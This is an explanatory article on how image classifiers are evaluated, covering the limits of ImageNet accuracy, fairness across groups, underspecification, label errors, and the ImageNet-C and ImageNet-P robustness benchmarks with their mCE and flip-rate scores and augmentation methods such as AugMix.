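# Robustness and fairness in the evaluation of image classifiers

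## What a single accuracy figure measures and what it hides

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "cucumber". Researchers usually compare classifiers by accuracy, the share of test pictures that a program labels correctly. In robustness evaluation, testers measure how far accuracy drops when the pictures are blurred, come from an unfamiliar setting or contain deliberate alterations. In fairness evaluation, they measure whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group of people, such as women or people with darker skin. A program with high overall accuracy can still do badly in both evaluations.

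### Images, labels and test sets

To train a modern classifier, a developer gathers a set of labelled images, called the training set. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. The model may have memorised these images, so the developer sets aside other labelled images as a test set. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test images from the same source as the training data.

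ImageNet has been the standard source for over a decade. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it at over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that ImageNet's makers ran on part of the collection from 2010. The contest data cover 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Researchers mostly test on the validation images, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) already did, and "ImageNet accuracy" normally means accuracy on those.

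One common measure, top-1 accuracy, is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring label is correct. Another, top-5 error, is the share for which the correct label is not among the model's five highest-scoring labels. It was the main measure in the ImageNet contest, where the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, the last year of its classification contest. A trained human's top-5 error is roughly 5%.

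The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard of timm, a library of vision models, is now EVA-02. Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 ImageNet-1k Models* lists its top-1 accuracy as 90.05% under the ordinary rules. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured 91.33% for the same model when they left out images that show none of the 1,000 classes and treated duplicate class names as interchangeable.

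EVA-02 is a supervised model, which means its developers trained it on ImageNet's labels. A vision-language model learns from images paired with text and classifies a new image by comparing it with the written name of every class and taking the closest match, so it needs no ImageNet labels. Chatbots that accept images can classify too, but they answer in free text, which testers must then translate into one of the 1,000 classes. The score depends a good deal on how they do this. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, on 625 of the classes. It scored 43.4% when it had to choose from the full list and any answer off the list counted as wrong, and 62.0% when it answered freely and the testers matched each answer to the nearest class name.

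### What the average leaves out

Accuracy is the fraction of test images that a model classifies correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when that fraction is a fair estimate of performance on future images. The test images must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the future images, and there must be enough of them. "Distribution" here means the whole source of images, including the proportions of different kinds, such as dogs, night shots and blurry phone pictures.

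ImageNet has enough images to measure overall accuracy precisely. At 90% accuracy on 50,000 images, the 95% margin of error from the choice of images is about a quarter of a percentage point either way. Independence is less certain, because researchers have spent years choosing designs by their scores on these same images. Even if all three conditions held perfectly, the figure would still be incomplete.

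Accuracy averages over images, so a group of images counts only in proportion to its size. A model that fails on every member of a group making up 1% of the test set loses only one percentage point. Scoring each group separately can reveal such failures, but scores for small groups are imprecise. ImageNet has an average of 50 validation images per class, so a 90% score on one class has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

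A single accuracy figure also averages over one distribution, so it can support conclusions about more images from the same source, but not about images from a hospital with a different camera. A distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given in testing or use. Freiesleben and Zezulka find good evidence that models tend to keep their ranking under such shifts, even where their scores drop.

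Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose a model screens 1,000 photographs of retinas, 50 of which show disease. If it calls every retina healthy, it is right 95% of the time but misses all 50 cases of disease. These misses are called false negatives. Another model might catch all 50 cases but wrongly flag 50 healthy people. Those errors are called false positives, and this model's accuracy is also 95%. Most people would much prefer a needless second examination to an untreated eye disease, but accuracy doesn't reflect that preference. With 1,000 classes, there are many more ways to be wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) shows one model making two very different errors that accuracy counts equally. The model called a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle, and it mistook a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, both of which are large white dogs.

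### An example with two groups

The points about groups and distributions are more closely related than they seem. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 images, 9,000 come from group A and 1,000 from group B. The arithmetic is the same whether the groups are people with lighter and darker skin or photographs taken by day and at night.

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall, 9,000 A and 1,000 B | Overall, equal groups |
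|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 97% | 70% | 94.3% | 83.5% |
| Model 2 | 94% | 94% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

On the original test set, Model 1 classifies 30 more images correctly than Model 2, with 270 more in group A and 240 fewer in group B. If the groups were equal in size, Model 1's accuracy would be 10.8 points lower and Model 2's would be the same, even though neither model would perform differently on any single kind of image. Model 1 has the higher accuracy only when group B makes up less than one ninth of the images.

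A fairness auditor would report a 27-point accuracy gap between the groups for Model 1. A robustness tester who evaluated the model on a more even mix of the two groups would report a 10.8-point loss under distribution shift. Both results reflect the same difference in accuracy, because Group B's share is 40 percentage points higher in the more even mix, and 0.4 × 27 = 10.8.

This equivalence holds only if accuracy within each group stays the same while the mix of groups changes. A dirty lens that degrades every picture lowers accuracy in both groups, and breaking down the clean test results by group would not predict that loss. Model 2's equal accuracy across groups also does not establish that it is fair, since its errors could be mostly false negatives in one group and mostly false positives in the other. Formal fairness criteria therefore specify which quantity must be equal.

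### Same accuracy, different models

Model 1 and Model 2 differ in clean accuracy by group, so a careful tester could tell them apart using only the original test set. Sometimes that test set can't distinguish two models at all. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source.

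Training starts from random internal values, and a number called the random seed determines these and other arbitrary choices. The algorithm reaches different solutions from different starting points. One might rely more on outlines and another more on fine texture. Both work on ordinary photographs, so the clean test cannot distinguish them, and the developer gets one or the other by luck. The difference appears only under conditions such as heavy pixelation, which destroys the texture.

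When a training procedure is underspecified, the data leave open which cues a model uses, and copies of the model end up using different ones. This differs from the better-known problem of shortcuts in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In that case, using the wrong cue improves accuracy on the training data, and one would expect every well-trained copy of the model to learn it. The sign of underspecification is therefore spread between copies, beyond any drop in accuracy they all share.

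D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the clean validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. They then tested all 50 copies on artificially degraded versions of those images, at the strongest setting. On pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times the clean figure. Accuracy varied much less under brightness changes, with a mean of 60.7% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on degraded images, since the correlations between the two were all statistically compatible with zero.

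A bigger model did not remove the problem. Thirty copies of BiT, which was first trained on a far larger image collection, averaged 86.2% accuracy on clean images and 55.5% on pixelated ones, where the spread shrank to 0.8 points. But on images with altered contrast, BiT's spread was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

The same paper has medical examples, with weaker evidence. Ten copies of a retina classifier varied more on a camera type absent from their training than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier showed different gaps between skin types, but only one of the four types the researchers checked varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), and they call the result exploratory. The ImageNet experiment provides much firmer evidence. It implies that a published robustness score from one trained copy could change by several points if the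 model were retrained with another seed.

### Wrong labels at the top of the ranking

So far "correct" has meant "matches the label", but ImageNet's labels are not always right. Its makers searched the web for each class name and asked workers whether that class was present in each picture. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, trace many of the problems to this procedure. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but it has only one label. A worker who sees only the suggestion "quill" may accept it for a picture of a feather boa. ImageNet also has a few duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", whose pictures look alike.

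Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet images from human raters, allowing several per image. They kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and discarded 3,163 images to which no label applied. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones among the weaker half of the models they tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of the recent progress therefore came from learning patterns in how the original labels were chosen. For example, desktop computers nearly always appear with a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that picked at random among the valid labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. The best models matched it 71% of the time.

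In a study by Vasudevan and colleagues, five reviewers examined by hand all 676 apparent errors that a model with 89.5% top-1 accuracy made on 20,000 images that already had multiple labels. About 44% were not clear errors. Of the 378 that remained, around 40% were "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would not make them. A second model, Greedy Soups, scored 90.9% by the usual top-1 rule and 98.6% once the reviewers gave credit for every valid label. This kind of review can overstate a model's accuracy, because nobody checks the images where the model's prediction matches a wrong label.

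Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images have multiple valid labels, and 3.8% show no ImageNet class. These figures are estimates, because the seven annotators were not wildlife experts and could see model predictions as they worked. Earlier audits, which used different rules, found multiple labels in 11% to 22% of images.

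GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6% on the new labels, while EVA-02's barely changed, from 91.33% to 91.38%. EVA-02 seems to have learned some of the many errors in the old labels, which would explain why correcting them helped it so little. By the audit's counts, it must reproduce the old label on at least a third of the images where that label is wrong but some ImageNet class is present.

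Small differences in rank are weak evidence that one model is better than another. On the original labels, the supervised model EfficientNetV2-XL beat SigLIP 2, a vision-language model, by 1.25 points, but on Volkov and colleagues' labels SigLIP 2 is ahead by 0.2 points. The gap is even smaller at the top of OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, which lists CoCa at 91.0% and the next model at 90.98%, both from 2022. That is a difference of about ten images, and changing the random seed moved ResNet-50's accuracy by more. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared their two models, the better one fixed 209 of the other's mistakes but made 170 new ones, so a net difference of ten could easily be due to chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one where scores are near the observed ceiling and the top models are no longer statistically distinguishable.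 By that definition, ImageNet's top-1 ranking looks saturated at the top, even though the models still make some obvious mistakes.

ImageNet's labeling problems carry over to other test sets, some of which reuse its images and labels while others apply its list of classes to new pictures. Volkov and colleagues estimate that six test sets with new pictures have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times that of ImageNet, on images where two strong models agree. Collections of "hard" images are especially likely to include mislabeled ones, because a wrong label makes any image look hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked 5,464 images from one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, against the new annotations and found that 32% had no correct label.

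## Corruption robustness and how ImageNet-C measures it

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, weather or compression not tailored to the model. Researchers usually measure it with ImageNet-C, a collection of degraded copies of ImageNet's validation images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the collection and a score, the mean corruption error (mCE). More recently, *SwordBench* (2026) applied it to methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image.

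### The definition

To define corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich start from clean accuracy, but degrade each image before the classifier sees it and average over the ways of degrading it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean image and $y$ is its correct label, both drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution behind the training data. A corruption $c$ is a function that degrades an image, for example by blurring it, and $C$ is the set of corruptions under study. The classifier $f$ gives the degraded image the label $f(c(x))$, and $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability that this label is correct. The outer symbol, $\mathbb{E}$, is an average over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. The 2019 paper misplaces one bracket; *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common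 Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as shown here.

Suppose fog and sensor noise are the only corruptions in a camera's images, and fog is three times as common as noise. If a classifier correctly classifies 70% of the foggy images and 50% of the noisy ones, its corruption robustness is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 50% = 65%.

The definition assumes that the degraded image has the same correct label as the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. The assumption is safe for a school bus in light fog, but doubtful when the fog is too thick for anyone to see the bus. Corruption robustness also differs from adversarial robustness, which depends on the worst small alteration that anyone could choose for a particular model.

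### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions in four families. The noise family has Gaussian noise (which resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light), shot noise (which arises because light comes in discrete particles) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, which bit errors can cause). The blur family has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur, the last of which occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. The weather family has snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital family has changes in contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the image.

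A program applies each corruption at five levels of severity to all 50,000 validation images, which produces 75 versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the program adds random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. The mildest level can be hard to notice, and the harshest can badly degrade the image. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because it often obscures the object. Level 5 can still help rank strong models, which may score nearly alike at levels 1 and 2, but a failure there is weaker evidence of a fault in the model than a failure at a milder level.

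Hendrycks and Dietterich want the test to show how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen before, much as people handle a new Instagram filter. Training on the test corruptions would inflate a model's score. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), prohibited training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages such training and requires researchers to disclose it, but allows training on other distortions, such as uniform noise.

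Developers still need degraded images to compare settings on, so the benchmark includes four extra corruptions, one for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) uses the four extras as intended, only to choose training settings. Others treat them as part of the test; *SwordBench*, for example, counts 19 corruptions.

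Researchers can easily break the training rule by accident. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, using a standard package of random image alterations called AutoAugment. They did not know at the time that the package included changes in brightness and contrast, which are also in the CIFAR-10 version of the test. They therefore warned readers not to compare the resulting scores directly with other published ones.

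### From error rates to mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, mislabels 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. An error rate of 60% would be poor on brightness but very good on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare a classifier's error rate on each corruption with AlexNet's on the same corruption.

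To score a classifier $f$, a tester runs it on corruption $c$ at each severity $s$ from 1 to 5 and records the share of wrong top-1 labels, $E^{f}_{s,c}$. The corruption error (CE) is the sum of these five error rates divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the plain average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

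On foggy images, for example, AlexNet's error averaged over the five severities is 81.9%, and ResNet-50's is about 54%. Dividing 54 by 81.9 gives ResNet-50 a CE of 66 for fog. The table lists the other values from the 2019 paper. The table's last column, relative CE, uses a second formula, given below.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
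| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
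| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

ResNet-50's 15 corruption errors add up to 1,153, for a mean of about 76.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.7 because they averaged the values before rounding them.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 measures its error relative to AlexNet's, not the percentage of images it gets wrong. Multiplying each CE by AlexNet's error on the same corruption gives ResNet-50's own error rates, which average about 61%, compared with about 79% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's error on clean images is 23.9%, so these corruptions make it wrong about two and a half times as often.

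### Relative mCE

A model can get a good mCE simply because it is good at classifying images in general. To isolate the damage that corruption does, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the model's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

On images corrupted with fog, ResNet-50's error rises by about 30 points, from 23.9% to 54%. AlexNet's rises by 38.4 points, from 43.5% to 81.9%, so ResNet-50's increase is 79% of AlexNet's. The relative mCE is the average of this ratio over all 15 corruptions, and for ResNet-50 it is 105.0.

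The two scores can disagree about which model is better. Here is an invented case with only two corruptions:

| | Clean error | Error in fog | Error with JPEG | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 45% | 75 | 112.5 |
| Model B | 36% | 68% | 51% | 85 | 77.5 |

Model A's CE is 60/80 = 75% in fog and 45/60 = 75% with JPEG compression. From clean images, its error rate rises by 40 points in fog and 25 with JPEG compression, while the baseline's rises by 40 and 20, so Model A's relative CEs are 100% and 125%. Model B's error rate rises by 32 and 15 points, which gives relative CEs of 80% and 75%. Model A has a lower mCE than Model B but a higher relative mCE.

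Model A is the better choice for actual use because it makes fewer mistakes on every kind of image in the table. Relative mCE alone is not a good basis for choosing a model. A program that guessed labels at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time with or without fog, so it would get a perfect relative mCE of zero. The score is useful for checking whether an improvement on degraded images goes beyond the improvement on clean ones.

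### The 2019 results

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested several well-known networks trained only on clean images, including VGG (2014), ResNet (2015), and the later DenseNet and ResNeXt. DenseNet combines information from more layers, and ResNeXt combines it from parallel branches.

| | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
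| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE did not improve. ResNet-50's error rate is 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and about 18 points lower on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better clean accuracy explains most of the gain and that robustness itself had barely changed.

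That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) instead divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. For the 2019 figures, this ratio is about 37% for AlexNet and 51% for ResNet-50, which looks like real progress. The two measures differ because AlexNet started with lower accuracy on clean images. Both are legitimate, so "barely changed" is a fair description of the drop in points but too strong as a general verdict.

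The finding also holds only up to ResNet. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, and its relative mCE is below 100. The newer designs therefore improved more on degraded images than on clean ones. Larger versions did better still, as the two ResNeXt rows show.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on the images before passing them to ResNet-50, and the model's mCE got worse, rising from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the program slightly blurred images that had no noise. A test with noise alone could have made the program look helpful, which supports the decision to test so many kinds of corruption.

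### ImageNet-P and stable predictions

The same paper introduced a companion test, ImageNet-P, for a different property. Someone points a phone at a dog and the image shifts by one pixel. The label should stay the same, whether or not it was correct to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this perturbation robustness and define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\Big]$$

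where $\varepsilon$ is a slight change to the image and $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of such changes. On the right-hand side, the model's own label for the unchanged image, $f(x)$, has replaced the correct label $y$.

ImageNet-P turns each validation image into short sequences of just over 30 frames. There are ten kinds of change: two noises, two blurs, snow, brightness, and small shifts, rotations, tilts and changes of scale. In most sequences each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the model changes its top label:

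$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big(f\big(x^{(i)}_{j}\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. For noise, the tester compares each frame with the clean original instead of the previous frame, because the speckles in one frame are unrelated to those in the next.

Flip probability differs from accuracy. If a model labels five frames of a dog as dog, dog, cat, dog, dog, it is right 80% of the time, and its label flips at two of the four steps between frames. If it answers "cat" five times, it is always wrong but has a flip probability of zero. A low flip probability is therefore of little use unless the model is also reasonably accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich care about flip probability because erratic answers undermine users' trust.

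The networks were surprisingly unstable. ResNet-18 changed its predicted label at 15.6% of the steps in sequences where the image slowly changed scale. Dividing this flip probability by AlexNet's gives a flip rate, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten kinds of change. ResNet-50 had an mFR of 58.0, and ResNeXt-101 had an mFR of 43.2.

A model that is more accurate under corruption is not always more stable. ResNet-18 has a lower (better) mCE than VGG-19, 84.7 compared with 88.9, but VGG-19 has the lower (better) mean flip rate, 66.9 compared with 72.8. VGG-19 also does better on a related score that measures how much a model's five highest-scoring labels change places.

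### Dividing by AlexNet

Dividing by AlexNet's error gives each corruption a different weight in the mCE. AlexNet's error is lowest on brightness (56.5%) and highest on impulse noise (92.3%), so one percentage point of error on brightness moves the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. Suppose model A has 10 points less error than model B on impulse noise, 7 points more on brightness, and the same error on every other corruption. Model A has the lower average error, but model B has the lower mCE, because 7/56.5 is greater than 10/92.3.

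Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", including one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average of error rates. The choice of baseline can change the ranking of classifiers with similar scores, although any baseline gives a usable scale. In practice the effect is often small. For example, ResNet-50's average error is 77% of AlexNet's, which is almost the same as ResNet-50's mCE.

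Relative mCE is much more sensitive to the baseline. AlexNet loses 13 points of accuracy to brightness changes and 17 to JPEG compression, compared with 49 to impulse noise. Relative CE divides a model's loss by AlexNet's, so small differences look large when AlexNet's loss is small. SqueezeNet, a compact network with roughly AlexNet's clean accuracy, has a relative CE of 229 on JPEG compression. Without elastic distortion and JPEG compression, ResNet-50's relative mCE would be 99.8 rather than 105.0, so those two corruptions explain its apparent decline relative to AlexNet. VGG-11 would still be at 117 without them.

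The reason to keep AlexNet as the baseline is mostly convention. Some adjustment for difficulty is sensible, and a fixed baseline makes a score from 2019 comparable with a new one. Fischer and Alemi report the plain average error alongside the mCE, which takes no extra effort and lets readers see whether the weighting matters.

### Equal weight for every corruption

The definition weights corruptions by their real-world frequency, but the mCE weights all fifteen equally. Frosted glass blur counts as much as motion blur, although people rarely take photographs through frosted glass. Three of the corruptions are types of noise and four are types of blur, so any method that helps with noise or blur in general reduces the error on several corruptions at once.

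Laugros and colleagues measured this overlap by training copies of the same network, each with one corruption mixed into its training images, and checking whether training on one corruption also helped with another. It often did among the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. They then compared four models that other researchers had trained to resist corruption with an ordinary ResNet-50. The four models' average CE was 10 to 22 points lower on the three noises, four blurs and pixelation, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven corruptions. The eight related corruptions on which these models improved most make up more than half of the 15 averaged in the mCE.

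Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some corruptions falls. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a ResNet-50 on images with added Gaussian noise and tested it on 12 of the 15 corruptions. Average accuracy rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 47.4% in fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% under contrast changes. Nearly all of the gain came from the three noise corruptions, which included the Gaussian noise used in training. Average accuracy on the other nine rose by only 0.3 points. If a camera's images were corrupted only by fog or noise, the model trained without added noise would be more accurate overall if fog were more than about 2.6 times as common as noise.

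Still, equal weights are hard to improve on for a general benchmark. A car in Norway and a camera in a warehouse operate in different conditions, and no single set of corruption frequencies would suit both. Publishing the 15 results separately, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did, lets users apply their own weights.

### JPEG compression of the stored images

Hendrycks and Dietterich state in their paper that they distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files. An image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage. The alternative is to corrupt each clean image in memory during the test and pass it straight to the model.

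Ford and colleagues found that results can differ greatly between images corrupted in memory and the released files. They trained the Inception v3 network on noisy images. At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, it classified 57% of the images correctly in memory but only 10% on the released files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Averaged over all five levels, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27.2 points in memory (from 40.3% to 67.5%), but by only 3.7 points on the files (from 36.6% to 40.3%).

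The stored files are still a reasonable choice, because everyone who downloads them tests on the same pixels. Many real photographs also contain noise followed by compression, since a phone compresses a picture after its sensor has added the noise. Testing in memory depends on extra software, and both Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues left out three of the 15 corruptions because they could not get them running. The 10% result is arguably useful too, since it shows that the model had learned to handle one precise kind of noise and little else.

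### Scores that share a name

Papers now use "mCE" for several different calculations. *PDE+* (2023) uses ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet as the baseline, on the CIFAR versions of the test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) does not divide by a baseline.

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) report two versions of the ImageNet-C score in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*. The first uses the released files with AlexNet as the baseline, and their ordinary ResNet-50 scores 75.3. The second uses 12 corruptions without the extra compression and takes that same ResNet-50 as the baseline, so it scores 100. Their new training method, which adds noise to random patches of an image, improves the score, where lower is better, by 5% in the first version and 13% in the second.

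Smaller differences arise before the image reaches the model. Different programs can produce different pixels when they open the same JPEG file or resize the same image. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) treats this as a separate robustness problem and introduces a test set built from three decoders and six resizing methods. Cropping and resolution can also matter, though *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that ImageNet-C is less sensitive to them than some other tests, and that its best test resolution is often the one used in training.

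Most of these departures are defensible. A weak baseline from 2012 is an odd reference point for CIFAR's small images, and a researcher studying noise has good reason to exclude JPEG damage. But the resulting numbers can mislead readers who put them in one table. Wang and colleagues released common evaluation code to address such inconsistencies. Some variation remains even under nominally identical rules. Lopes and colleagues reported a score of 75.3 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 1.4 points better than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for the same design, so a gap of that size between two papers is poor evidence that one method beats another.

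## Whether ImageNet-C scores carry over to other degraded images

A good ImageNet-C score is useful mainly if it predicts how a classifier will handle damage the benchmark leaves out, such as glare on a lens or a badly exposed photograph. Researchers have checked this by testing models on new simulated corruptions, on real photographs taken in difficult light, and on distortions that are rare even on the web. Models that rank high on ImageNet-C tend to rank high on other tests of degraded images. But a training method that improves the ImageNet-C score often improves results on other tests by less, and sometimes not at all.

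### How developers raised the score

Most methods for improving ImageNet-C scores are forms of data augmentation, in which a program alters the training images at random so that the model sees more variety. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced one of the best known. The program makes three altered copies of a training image. For each copy it picks one, two or three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them one after another. It then blends the copies pixel by pixel and blends the result with the original:

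$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, g_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $g_i(x)$ is the copy made by the $i$-th chain of operations. The weights $w_i$ are random and add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $m$ is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the final image and the copies make up 30%, 18% and 12%. Blending adds variety without making the picture unrecognisable, as a long chain of operations can.

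The program does this twice, which gives the model three versions of each image, including the original. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes for these three versions, and let $M$ be their average. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\Big)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so the second term is zero when the model gives the same probabilities for all three versions. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

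To follow ImageNet-C's rules, Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur and operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness out of AugMix. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of the test, random chains of operations alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding the blending and the consistency term cut it to 11.2%.

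DeepAugment passes training images through a second network that outputs images, and distorts its internal values to produce odd-looking but recognisable pictures. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports an mCE of 60.4 with DeepAugment alone and 53.6 with DeepAugment and AugMix together, the latter more than 23 points better than ordinary training. The combination reached 44.5 on a more accurate network.

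Other developers train with noise, as Lopes and colleagues did with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to patches of the training images. ANT learns which noise causes the most classification errors. A third approach is to train first on a much larger image collection. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an mCE of 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a newer design trained with up-to-date methods, and 50.7 after adding their own technique.

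### Corruptions that do not resemble the original fifteen

A method can follow the rule against training on the test corruptions and still produce training images that look much like the test images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give motion blur as an example. Models whose training images included overlaid, shifted copies of a picture did much better on motion blur than an ordinary model. They had never trained on blur itself, but overlapping copies look like it.

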